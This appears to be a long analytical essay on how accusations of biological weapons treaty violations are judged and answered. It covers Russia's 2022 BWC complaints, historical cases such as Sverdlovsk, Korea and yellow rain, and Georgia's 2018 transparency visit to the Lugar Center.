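Russia's answer is right about the filings. Any member may raise any problem under Article V and complain under Article VI, and no rule requires it to convince others first. Russia went to the consultative meeting before going to the Council, although it did not have to. As a Council member, it could propose a resolution, which complainants outside the Council cannot do. No rule excludes evidence that an army has seized, though The Trench points out that Russia had obtained these papers by breaking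 the UN Charter. Treating an unpopular complaint as an abuse in itself would also be dangerous, because the next state to make one may have a real violation to report.

Critics of Russia have a stronger case about how it behaved once the procedures had begun. Members who consult under Article V also promise to cooperate in solving the problem. But Russia refused a simple request for readable documents, added new issues during the meeting and prepared a statement on the outcome before it had heard the other side. Under Article VI, it resubmitted a dossier that had just failed to persuade the treaty's members, and asked for a commission that would have included Russia and had a deadline too short for serious work. Some of these acts could have innocent explanations, such as haste in wartime or an honest belief that the answers were evasive, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for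 all of them together.

The accused governments did not behave perfectly either. In the Council debates of 27 October and 2 November, France, Britain and the United States mostly attacked Russia's motives and did not go through the evidence again. This was partly excusable because Ukraine and the United States had already answered in detail in Geneva. But the Geneva meeting was closed to the public and the Council debates were not, so the public saw the weaker reply.

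## Telling a false accusation from an honest mistake and from a true charge

Whether Russia abused the treaty's procedures depends partly on what its officials believed, which cannot be known from the papers they filed in Geneva and New York. Anyone who judges a noncompliance accusation has to ask whether the charge is true and, separately, whether the accuser believes it. Governments have made false charges sincerely, and a habitual liar may one day report a real breach, yet people often treat a false charge as proof that the accuser lied, or an accuser's history of lying as proof that the charge is false. An accuser can also be indifferent to the truth, which is bad faith even though it falls short of lying.

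Six earlier disputes differ on both questions. In four of them (Sverdlovsk, Korea, AIDS and Iraq), admissions or internal papers later revealed much of what the governments had known, so the verdicts below rest on more evidence than outsiders could have had at the time.

| Charge | Was it true? | Did the accuser believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States against the Soviet Union over anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1980 | Yes | Apparently yes |
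| North Korea, China and the Soviet Union against the United States over the Korean War, 1952 | No | Some soldiers did at first; leaders kept it going after they had reason to know better |
| Soviet Union against the United States over AIDS, 1980s | No | No |
| United States against the Soviet Union over "yellow rain", 1981 | Very probably not | Apparently yes, at first |
| Cuba against the United States over a crop pest, 1997 | Probably not | Unclear |
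| United States against Iraq, 2003 | No | Largely, but with little care over particulars |

### Sverdlovsk: a true charge and a false denial

In the spring of 1979 dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. The following March the United States asked Moscow for an explanation and said publicly that the outbreak raised doubts about Soviet compliance with the BWC. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

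That reply was plausible, because anthrax infects cattle and people occasionally catch it from meat. The main evidence against it was second-hand reports that victims had died of lung disease. Natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, so inhaled cases should raise suspicion. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and one of the best-known outside experts on these weapons, still found the meat story credible in the late 1980s.

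In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson took a team to the city. Local pathologists had kept tissue from the autopsies. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound on a single day. Someone there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machinery had run for hours. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, a paper on detecting outbreaks, reports 77 confirmed inhalation cases and 68 deaths from a release that may have been as small as several milligrams.

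The American charge was therefore right, although for more than a decade a fair-minded scientist could doubt it.

### Korea and AIDS: charges that their makers knew to be false

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister told the UN that American aircraft had dropped insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China soon claimed 955 such flights over its north-east in about a month. The charge was somewhat plausible because Japan had used germ weapons in China in the Second World War, and the United States had afterwards shielded the Japanese scientists in exchange for their data.

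Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, describes what outsiders could see at the time. China and North Korea rejected repeated offers of an investigation from the World Health Organization and the Red Cross, and instead invited commissions organised by Soviet-controlled bodies. The best-known commission, led by the British scientist Joseph Needham, published 669 pages but did no fieldwork and, as Needham admitted, took the evidence on trust. Western biologists objected that the report linked insects to germs they do not carry and described them in cold that would have frozen them. A US policy of February 1950 ruled out using such weapons except in retaliation, which was a strong point in the government's defence, but the policy was secret and the government did not cite it. The only agent the US had ready during the Korean War was a wheat disease,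 which the accusers never mentioned.

Twelve Soviet documents became public in 1998. In one, a resolution of 2 May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious". Others described how Soviet officers had helped to fabricate evidence. Some caution is warranted because the documents first appeared in a Japanese newspaper, according to The Nation's *Bioterrorism Hits Home*, and came out of a power struggle in which Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief, was using the affair against a rival. But a Russian archive published the full text of one of them in 2010, and a Chinese source supports their main claim.

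That source is a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health division in Korea. He wrote it in 1997, and a Chinese journal published it in 2013, after his death. Wu recalled that on 29 January 1952 a Chinese unit reported finding about 80 insects in the snow near its trenches. His laboratory found no dangerous germs on them, and he found nobody suspiciously ill. He reported this to his commander, Peng Dehuai, who called him an American agent and then ordered him to carry on. Wu also recalled a telegram in which the party's Central Committee conceded that the enemy had not used germ weapons but said the army could still use the scare to improve hygiene.

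If Wu is right, the accusation began as an honest alarm among soldiers and became a fraud as it moved up the hierarchy. Beliefs within a government can differ by rank and change from month to month, so it is better to ask who believed the charge, and when, than whether "China" believed it.

No one has found an honest mistake behind the AIDS campaign, in which Soviet media claimed in the 1980s that American military scientists had created the virus. In September 1985 the KGB told its Bulgarian counterpart that it wanted foreign opinion to blame the disease on secret American weapons experiments that had got out of control. Historians later found the message in the Bulgarian archives, and in 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's part. Scientists had good evidence against the story while it was spreading. In 1986 researchers reported signs of the virus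 in blood taken in central Africa in 1959, long before anyone could have engineered it.

Many people who repeated the AIDS story believed it. Leitenberg (2019) reports in *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* that they included a large share of African Americans. Calling a campaign dishonest therefore doesn't mean that everyone who repeats its claims is dishonest. He also lists Soviet campaigns against a malaria research unit in New Delhi, which the World Health Organization ran with American support, and a medical centre in Lahore, both of which closed.

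### Yellow rain: an honest mistake that became hard to correct

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use against resistance forces in Laos and Cambodia. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) traces the charge to Hmong refugees from Laos, who from 1975 described aircraft spraying villages with substances that killed people and animals. Most described an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs. The symptoms matched no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a US Army toxicologist, noticed that they resembled those caused by trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. Laboratories then reported finding those toxins in samples.

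In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined one of the yellow samples under a microscope and found that it was mainly pollen. At least 100 other samples were also mainly pollen. American analysts maintained the accusation but revised their theory to account for this, and at a briefing that November Watson suggested that the pollen was part of the weapon, because as dust it would hold the toxin in the victim's lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, which would be very odd for a Soviet factory product.

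Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, conclude that yellow rain was bee droppings. In March 1984 Meselson and two bee experts in Thailand watched wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings as the poison. Meselson was a leading critic of the charge, but British, Australian, Canadian, French, Swedish and American government investigators also found the samples indistinguishable from bee droppings. The droppings do not explain the illness and deaths that refugees described, which disease and ordinary munitions are more likely to have caused. Some writers still want the refugees' testimony investigated further, and Tucker called the affair a persisting mystery.

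The best evidence that American officials believed the charge is that they wanted others to check it. The Carter administration protested privately to the three governments before going public, and the United States co-sponsored a UN resolution for an international inquiry. The resolution passed in December 1980 by 78 votes to 17. Officials who had invented the story would have been taking a large risk. But Meselson and Robinson found that investigators had dismissed and withheld contrary evidence. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) records that the government repeated the charge in its compliance reports through 1987. The government had still not withdrawn the charge by 2001.

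### Cuba's crop pest

On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying aircraft crossed Cuba with permission, on its way to an anti-drug operation in Colombia. The crew of a Cuban airliner saw it release something. On 18 December inspectors in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny crop pest that Cuba said was new to the country. Cuba concluded that the aircraft had dropped the insects.

The United States said its pilot had seen the airliner below him and released smoke to mark his position. It later added that the spray tank was carrying extra fuel. *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), an item in the newsletter of the verification institute VERTIC, records Cuba's main counter-argument, that the outbreak was 600 kilometres from the part of Cuba closest to an already infested country. But an American entomologist told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the pest was widespread in the Caribbean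 and Central America, so it could have arrived with trade or travellers. The two-month gap is consistent with either explanation, because such a small insect can breed several generations in that time.

At the consultative meeting in Geneva that August, Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions, and the United States objected that it had already given the facts. Delegates did not think a field investigation was needed, according to a news report carried by FAS. The chairman, Ian Soutar, said that the flight and the infestation were both real but that nobody had established a causal link. In the BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some members said there had been too little time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult.

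Members then sent in written comments. Tamayo reported in the Miami Herald in 1999 that eight Western states found the charge false or unproven and that China and Vietnam could not draw "definite conclusions". In December Soutar blamed the lack of a finding on the subject's technical complexity and the passage of time.

The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) points out that neither side pressed for a decisive test. Cuba did not challenge the Americans to show that the aircraft could not disperse insects or their eggs, and the United States did not ask for an independent genetic comparison between the Cuban insects and those elsewhere in the Caribbean. Such a comparison would have been cheap, and a match with a neighbouring island would have done much to clear the pilot.

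It is hard to say whether Cuba believed its charge. It complained about one dated event, asked Washington first, sought technical help from the UN's food agency and stopped pursuing the matter after the meeting. CIA plots to poison Fidel Castro in the 1960s also gave it reason to be suspicious. But the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas studied 12 Cuban allegations made since 1962 and judged that none was likely to be true. According to Tamayo's report of his study, Cuba never published the most basic scientific data, and only one Cuban scientist had publicly supported the charges.

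### Iraq in 2003

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories to make more. The main source on the factories was an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned. The CIA had not interviewed him before the war, and some of its own officers doubted him. After the invasion an American-led search team reported that it had found no biological weapons stocks and that Iraq had abandoned its germ weapons programme in the mid-1990s.

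A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had altered those judgements, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used them. Most officials probably believed that Iraq had such weapons, since it had lied to UN inspectors about a real programme until 1995. But an accuser can sincerely believe the general charge and still be reckless about the specific claims used to persuade others, as these officials were when they presented a doubtful source as solid.

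### Signs of bad faith, and how they fail

Critics of an accuser commonly point to four kinds of behaviour, and each also occurs among honest accusers.

Refusing visits counts most clearly against an accuser that also controls the evidence, as China and North Korea did in 1952. Declining to visit the accused's laboratory, as Russia did in Georgia in 2018, is a weaker sign because the host chooses the rooms and the day. The Soviet Union hid much from the British and American experts it admitted to its institutes in 1991. An honest sceptic can reasonably refuse a short tour, but should be able to say what kind of visit would be worth making. Visits can also change a sincere believer's mind. According to The Trench, Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist, visited American sites and realised that the story he had heard about a secret American programme was untrue, and he defected in 1992.

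A better sign is that the accuser reached its conclusion before hearing the reply, though this suggests a closed mind and not necessarily a lie. Russia did so in Geneva in 2022, when it drafted its statement early. In 1952 a lawyers' group spent two weeks in North Korea and repeated the official charges word for word. A leaked British record of July 2002 described "the intelligence and facts" about Iraq as "being fixed around the policy". But even a truthful accuser has reached a view before it accuses, and diplomats often write drafts early. A stronger sign is that the draft does not change after the other side has answered. The American position on yellow rain did not change either, although the people who held it seem to have been sincere.

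Accusers with true charges also add to them. The United States first accused the Soviet Union over an outbreak in one city, and defectors later described a network of weapons institutes, which strengthened the original charge. In Korea the accusers moved from smallpox in 1951 to infected insects in 1952, and then to animal and crop diseases, without proving any of these claims. The warning sign is that an accuser makes a new claim without defending or withdrawing the one already answered. Cuba did not do this at Geneva, where it kept to its claim about one flight and one insect.

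The best sign that an accusation is deliberately false, rather than mistaken or true, is that the accuser avoids neutral fact-finding. China and North Korea refused it in 1952, and the Soviet Union spread the AIDS story through newspapers without bringing it to a treaty body. The United States sought an inquiry into yellow rain, and Cuba asked for one in 1997. However, the United States never took Sverdlovsk to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 2003 it went to war in Iraq while UN inspectors, who had found no weapons in some 700 inspections, were asking for more time. An accuser can also request an inquiry that is not neutral, as Russia did when it proposed a commission on which it would sit. Resistance from the accused is not the same kind of evidence, since the Soviet Union and its allies opposed the yellow rain inquiry although the charge was very probably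 false.

How an accuser treats its own doubters is a less familiar sign and possibly a more useful one. Wu's commander called him a traitor for reporting that the laboratory had found nothing, and Wu later helped persuade a reluctant lieutenant to lie to Needham's commission about where he had found fleas. Outsiders rarely see such episodes while they are happening, but they can ask whether scientists in the accusing country have put their names to the charge and released the samples.

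Only internal records can prove that an accuser knew a charge was false, and in the Korean case they took 46 years to appear. Until such records appear, an outside observer can show only that the accuser was careless or refused to accept correction. Russia's conduct in 2022 fits three of the four signs, counting its proposed commission as an evasion of neutral inquiry. This is good evidence that Russia did not care whether its claims were true, but weaker evidence that everyone who made them knew they were false.

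### How much a strain in a freezer should count

None of this behaviour proves or disproves the charge. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly each piece of evidence points towards a weapons programme. The observer starts with the odds that a laboratory hides weapons work, then multiplies them by the chance of finding the evidence in a weapons laboratory divided by the chance of finding it in a lawful one. If the two chances are nearly equal, the odds hardly change, however alarming the evidence looks.

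These numbers are invented to show the method. Imagine 1,000 state laboratories that work on dangerous germs, 20 of which hide weapons work. All 20 keep anthrax in a freezer, and so do 95 per cent of the 980 lawful ones. Suppose inspectors then look for something rarer, a mill that grinds dried spores small enough to penetrate the lungs and has no lawful use the laboratory can document. They would find one in 40 per cent of the weapons laboratories and in 0.2 per cent of the lawful ones.

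| Laboratories | Hiding weapons work | Lawful | Share hiding weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| With anthrax in the freezer | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |
| With anthrax and the unexplained mill | 8 | 1.9 | 81% |

Finding the anthrax raises the probability of a weapons programme from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. Finding the mill as well raises it to about 81 per cent, because the mill is 200 times as common in the weapons laboratories as in the others. If inspectors look for the mill and don't find it, the probability falls only to about 1.3 per cent, since most of the weapons laboratories in the example have hidden theirs or do that work elsewhere.

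Someone who distrusts the United States might start at 20 per cent. The anthrax would raise that person's estimate to 20.8 per cent, and the mill would raise it to 98 per cent. The two observers still disagree about the laboratory, but they should agree that the anthrax in the freezer barely changes the odds.

Adding more weak evidence doesn't help much either. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the anthrax, would raise the first observer's estimate from 2.0 to only 3.3 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, because a laboratory that stores anthrax for diagnosis probably stores plague for the same reason. American officials have relied on this kind of evidence too. In May 2002 John Bolton, an undersecretary of state, described Cuba's sophisticated biomedical industry and then accused the country of "at least a limited" offensive germ weapons effort, as Brugger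 (2002) reported. Most countries with such an industry have no germ weapons, and according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, Washington produced no hard evidence.

Some pathogens are stronger evidence than others. Only two laboratories in the world have international approval to hold smallpox virus, so finding it anywhere else would be serious. It still would not prove a weapons program, since in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of it in an old storeroom at an American government research campus.

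In Iraq, UN inspectors found evidence of the stronger kind in import records, which showed that in 1988 the country had bought about 39 tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, when its hospitals needed well under a tonne a year. That discrepancy helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made germ weapons. When inspectors searched again in 2002 and 2003 and found no weapons, everyone should have lowered their estimate of the chance that Iraq still had them, at least a little. Some American officials instead took the lack of finds as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons, but a search cannot test an accusation if finding nothing also counts as proof of it.

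About 95 per cent of the cases that doctors saw in Rhodesia's anthrax epidemic of the late 1970s were uncomplicated skin infections, according to *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic*. The dozens of lung cases in Sverdlovsk are therefore strong evidence that spores were released into the air. They are weaker evidence of a weapons programme, because a defence laboratory could also have an accident, and *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes that vaccine research on anthrax can closely resemble weapons research. The scale of production at the facility and the testimony of people who had worked in the programme settled that it was making weapons.

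An accusation is evidence only if the accuser is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Leitenberg counts about 20 Soviet allegations between 1949 and 1988 that the United States used germ weapons, and considers them all false. A new charge from such a source should change an observer's view very little. Any document that comes with it is still worth checking, because the accuser's record does not change what a genuine inspection report contains.

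### The danger of crying disinformation

Governments that call an accusation disinformation may help a real violator to escape. The Soviet Union dismissed the charge over Sverdlovsk as slander while it was running the largest germ weapons programme in history. If other governments routinely treated such charges as propaganda, a violator could escape just by denouncing its accuser. A dishonest accuser's target may still be guilty, since two hostile states can both be breaking the treaty.

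False charges also do damage. Leitenberg attributes to Meselson the view that a false allegation of germ warfare is the next worst thing to a true one, because it suggests that a country has such weapons, has used them and has got away with it. Zilinskas worried that some governments might then decide they needed their own. Careless charges make later ones harder to believe, as the yellow rain charges did.

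The best reply is to decide whether to investigate without considering the accuser's honesty, and to give the investigation to people whom neither side controls. According to Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain*, this requires interviewers to check and recheck testimony and avoid leading questions, a second laboratory to confirm any trace of poison, and outside experts to be free to challenge the theory. *Epidemic field investigation*, a paper on testing such allegations, recommends the steps that epidemiologists follow in an ordinary outbreak, which are to confirm the diagnosis, define what counts as a case, map the cases by time and place, and compare people who fell ill with similar people who did not. Meselson's team relied on such mapping in Sverdlovsk, 13 years after the deaths and without most of the hospital files. The American interviewers in the Thai camps began with people who said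 they had witnessed attacks, so they had no comparison group.

A commission's neutrality depends on who chose its members, who collected its samples and whether its investigators could go somewhere their hosts had not suggested, not on whether its title includes the word "international". Needham's group called itself the International Scientific Commission, but one side in the war had invited it and supplied its samples, and its only bacteriologist was also a KGB general.

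Neutral investigators also need the consent of whoever controls the site, and Meselson's team got into Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet state had collapsed. Until investigators have access, a careful government can say that a lawful laboratory could have produced the evidence offered so far, and name a finding that would change its assessment. It should call a charge disinformation only when it can also show that the accuser knew the charge was false or did not care whether it was true.

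## Answering an accusation with documents, visits and public statements

A laboratory or ministry has to decide whom it wants to persuade before it answers a weapons accusation. The accuser is usually the least likely to be persuaded. Russia refused to send anyone to the Lugar Center in 2018, and in 2022 it said it was unsatisfied after detailed American and Ukrainian presentations. Answering the accuser's questions in writing is still worthwhile, because other governments can later check whether they were answered.

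Those other governments are a better audience. In Geneva in 2022, nearly as many states responded cautiously to the charge as called it fabricated. Their officials need material that their own experts can test, and they need it early enough to get instructions from their capitals. The local public has more immediate worries. A Georgian with hepatitis C who had heard that the medicine was an illegal vaccine wanted to know whether it was safe, and could not have learned that from a diplomatic paper. For many people in Tbilisi, the best answer may have been the centre's COVID-19 testing in 2020. According to the fact-checking project EUfactcheck, the centre tested hundreds of people and returned results in a day.

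Officials can easily forget the laboratory's own staff, who should see the ministry's statement before the public does. Relatives and reporters will ask them about the charge, and they are the people most likely to notice a mistake in the statement.

### The first statement

The first reply is usually a short denial, and it often fails because it omits a true detail that the accuser already has. On 15 September 2018, four days after Giorgadze presented his papers, Zurab Abashidze, Georgia's special representative for relations with Russia, answered on Georgian television. According to an Interfax report reproduced by the research group SSPC (2023), he said that the laboratory belonged to Georgia, that the Georgian budget paid for its work and that nobody carried out secret experiments there.

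Abashidze was right about the ownership. But his reported remarks do not mention the US Army research unit in the building, which the Russian foreign ministry had already made its main example in 2015 (TASS, 2015). Georgia had also taken over the full running costs only that year, and American money still paid for some of the research. Abashidze needed only two more sentences to say that a few American military scientists worked there and what they studied. Because he left this out, Russia could present a publicly known fact as something Georgia was hiding.

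A claim that nobody can check causes similar trouble. At the UN that October, Georgia's deputy representative said that recognised Russian experts had visited the centre several times and found nothing suspicious. She may have been right, but Georgian officials later told Leitenberg that the Russian inspection reported in 2013 had never taken place. If she had given the experts' names and the dates of their visits, that would have settled the matter.

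Staying silent can also do harm. According to Myth Detector, the Russian foreign ministry said in May 2020 that it had asked Georgia in June 2019 about access for Russian experts and had received no answer. If so, Georgia gave Moscow a real grievance that a one-page letter could have prevented.

However, no government can argue every point again each time an accuser repeats it. In 1TV's *Georgian Foreign Ministry describes Russia's statement on Lugar Center as another misinformation*, the ministry said that it had already answered extensively and would not discuss the matter again. This policy is sensible if the earlier answer is easy to find and the ministry attaches it.

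### Documents that existed before the charge

Documents published before an accusation are stronger evidence than those written in response, because nobody can say that the accused invented them to answer it. For example, the 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry was already public, so anyone could compare the text with Russia's summary, which overstated the clauses on samples and secrecy.

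Yearly declarations under the BWC work in a similar way. Georgia's entry for the Lugar Center lists the floor area at each containment level, the number of staff, the contractors, the funding sources and the publication policy. An outsider can compare these figures with the building. The American declarations omit American work abroad, so it can't be checked this way. Russia had been asking for a form to cover it since the 2016 review conference, according to the non-governmental network BWPP. In Caucasus Watch's *Russia expresses concerns over Lugar Center*, the Russian ministry complained that Washington had still not supplied the information. The United States could have added a page on its Tbilisi unit to its own declaration without a new form, though it would have seemed to accept that the unit needed special explanation.

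Scientific papers give outsiders methods and results to criticise. The centre's staff helped discover a relative of smallpox, now called Akhmeta virus after a Georgian region, and described it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. But a laboratory would not publish a secret project, so papers can only show its staff's other work. Accusers also read papers and may misrepresent them. In 2018 the centre was studying a coronavirus found in local bats, which is ordinary work in a region with many bats but would have been easy to misdescribe two years later, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

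A detailed rebuttal is most useful when it explains what the accuser's document really is, because it then accounts for the evidence instead of only denying the charge. In November 2018 the BBC reported that Giorgadze's papers were genuine but recorded a legitimate hepatitis C programme using approved drugs. In March 2022 biologists who could read the Ukrainian papers reviewed them for The Intercept within about a week of Russia's defence ministry releasing them, in time to answer the charge the day after President Putin used it to justify the invasion.

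It is hard to tell how many governments such rebuttals persuaded, because many of the states that sided with the accused in Geneva were US allies and might have done so anyway.

### The visit of November 2018

Georgia also opened the laboratory to foreign experts. In late July 2018, before Giorgadze's papers and Kirillov's briefing, it invited every member of the BWC to send experts to the Lugar Center that November. France had hosted the first of these voluntary visits, which diplomats call peer reviews, in 2013, followed by Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, then Germany, then Morocco. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024), a comparison by the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that Morocco also wanted to improve its own controls and encourage cooperation. Georgia used its review to answer accusations from a hostile neighbour.

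The official account is Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), a working paper submitted to the other BWC members. Nineteen experts and diplomats took part, from 17 countries in Europe (Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Montenegro, and Bosnia and Herzegovina), Asia (Malaysia, Myanmar, Kazakhstan and Iraq), Africa (Uganda, Mali and Cameroon) and the Americas (the United States, Colombia and Chile). Three observers also attended, from the EU's diplomatic service, the BWC's support unit and King's College London. Germany paid the travel costs of anyone who asked, which helped poorer countries to attend.

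This team was broad but not fully independent. The United States was one of the accused. Germany paid for the exercise and had an expert on the team, and the German armed forces' Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology helped Georgia run it. But a Malaysian defence official led the team and wrote the first draft of its report, and a country such as Myanmar had no obvious reason to protect the Pentagon.

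Georgia also submitted a separate report by the observer from King's College London. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) describes a more political occasion than the working paper does. On the first morning the visitors got off their bus in front of television cameras, including those of at least one Russian channel. Georgia's deputy foreign minister told those present that the visit was a "tool to counter false media propaganda". Most of the visitors refused to speak to the press because they had no instructions from home.

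The visitors then had a technical briefing. In 2017 the centre had tested about 3,400 samples of soil, rodents, parasites, food and human material for especially dangerous pathogens, and only 18 produced confirmed cultures. Some rooms built for biosafety level 3 had never passed certification, so staff used them for less dangerous work. The visitors toured every level 2 laboratory in two groups and asked for documents such as safety minutes, sample forms and training records. They also saw the animal house, which the centre did not use for animals. The absence of animals is modest evidence against a weapons programme, since people who develop biological weapons usually need to test them on animals.

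The visitors also entered the US Army unit's laboratory, where nine American military personnel worked, according to Lentzos. Its scientists described studies of fevers, gut and respiratory infections, HIV and drug-resistant bacteria. One project identified the mosquitoes, sand flies and ticks found in Georgia and mapped where they lived. This project may be the basis for Russia's later claim that the centre studied insects as carriers of dangerous agents, though Russia did not name a project. The Americans said that none of their work was classified and that they could publish all of it.

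On the second day, four visitors with experience of high-containment work spent three hours in the level 3 laboratory and heard how the electronic system for tracking germ samples works. The others looked at the incinerator, warehouses, generators and offices, including those of the American unit. Lentzos writes that by the end the team was confident it had seen every part of the site.

The team wrote its report without its hosts in the room. The members did not seriously disagree, but they took almost three hours over 11 paragraphs because they knew how governments would use the text. They found that the laboratories' size, staff and germs matched Georgia's declaration, and that the equipment suited the stated purposes. They "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". The rules allowed the hosts to suggest corrections and to protect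 national interests, but Lentzos mentions no changes made on those grounds.

This conclusion is careful and narrower than some later accounts of it. A week after the visit, Lentzos (2018) called the charges against the Lugar Center and similar laboratories unfounded in *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger*. The weakness of Russia's evidence supports that judgement better than a two-day tour of one site does. JAMnews wrote that the visitors had come to investigate Russia's allegations, although the invitation had ruled out any formal judgement on compliance.

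The centre had more than three months' notice of the visit, and the team took no samples, relying on observation, documents and interviews, so it could not rule out several things. It could not check unrecorded work from earlier years or follow strains and data that had gone to the United States. Nor could it test the gravest charge, that patients had died in a drug experiment, because the patients were treated in clinics across Georgia.

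Lentzos thought the visit exemplary but criticised the formal interviews, written questions and map coordinates because they made it look like an inspection and so might put off future hosts. That is a good reason for a country under no suspicion to keep such visits informal. An accused laboratory has more to gain from the stricter methods, since outsiders will give little weight to a friendly tour.

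### Russia's objection to arranged visits

Russia replied to Georgia's invitation on 10 October 2018. In a note to other BWC members, it said that Georgia wanted "to create an illusion of legitimacy and transparency" and that it saw no value in taking part. It argued more generally against such visits three years later, in the Russian Federation's *Statement by the Representative of the Russian Delegation* (2021). The delegate said that visits "at one's invitation" lack a clear purpose, an effective method and objective criteria, so governments can manipulate them for political ends. He wanted a legally binding verification system instead.

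Much of Russia's criticism of these visits is right. Georgia and Germany themselves wrote that such visits are "no substitute for verification". The host picks the date and the laboratory, and staff can remove vials or files in an afternoon. The Tbilisi team also had not agreed what would count as failure, such as how many anthrax vials would be too many. But Russia was wrong to say that these visits have no objective or method, since the Georgian visit had a written aim and a list of permitted techniques. A large fermenter or a reinforced production hall is also much harder to remove than a vial, so an arranged visit can still provide some evidence against large-scale production.

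Russia could also have tested its objection by joining the visit, but it stayed away and lost the chance to show that the visit was a sham. The rules required the team to record any disagreement among its members in its report. A Russian expert who was refused access to a room or a document could have had that fact published in a report signed by representatives of 17 other countries.

The two governments came closer to agreement in May 2020. Caucasus Watch's *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again* reports that Georgia offered to include Russian experts in another multinational visit but refused a purely Russian one. Russia welcomed the offer to include its experts. It asked for access to every building, including the American unit's rooms, and, according to InterPressNews' *Russian Foreign Ministry says Russian specialists should have access to all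 buildings*, to any document. It also insisted that no other country or international organisation take part.

The last condition is the hardest to justify. The 2018 team had already seen the American rooms, so the demand to enter them need not have blocked an agreement. But if only Russians had visited, Russia and Georgia would probably have published opposite reports, with no neutral witness to say which was accurate. A multinational team whose Russian members chose some of the rooms on the day would have met most of Russia's objection to a staged tour.

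### Reciprocal visits in the 1990s

Britain, the United States and Russia once tried a more demanding arrangement. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and described a secret germ weapons programme. Under pressure, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, let British and American experts visit four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations before the visits gave staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The visitors still saw chambers for testing explosions and airborne germs, and milling machines that their hosts said were for grinding salt. The arranged visits therefore produced evidence of a real programme, largely because Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for.

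In September 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia, Britain and the United States made a formal agreement in Moscow. Russia said that it had ended offensive research, and it agreed to open any non-military biological site to visits. FAS reproduces the joint statement, in which all three also promised to examine whether any of their facilities had equipment or capacity that did not fit the facility's stated purpose. A working group would arrange visits to military laboratories "on a reciprocal basis", according to a State Department summary that FAS also carries. Washington was ambivalent about reciprocity from the start. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the United States had complied with the treaty while Russia had to deal with 20 years of Soviet violations, and dismissed the idea of a gesture in return.

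British and American teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian teams visited three American sites in February and March 1994 and one in Britain in late March, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. At three of the Russian sites, the Western teams found signs of the old weapons programme, such as chambers for testing airborne germs and space for weapons-filling lines. The Russians chose two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, an American government centre for animal diseases and a vaccine company in Liverpool. They suspected the Liverpool company of making anthrax. It had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine made elsewhere, and with help from government advisers it gave the visitors enough access to show this.

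Pfizer was much less willing. It feared for its trade secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry's anger lasted for years and contributed to the US rejection of the BWC inspection protocol in 2001.

The arrangement then stalled over military laboratories, which Russia never opened to the visitors. At meetings in London and Moscow in 1994, the three sides argued over what counted as one site, how long a visit could last and how fully Russia would describe its past programme. They also failed to resolve the question of laboratories that each of them ran outside its own territory. The American and British governments had other business with Russia that seemed more urgent and more likely to succeed. The last recorded step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister to the American secretary of state in April 1996, which nobody answered.

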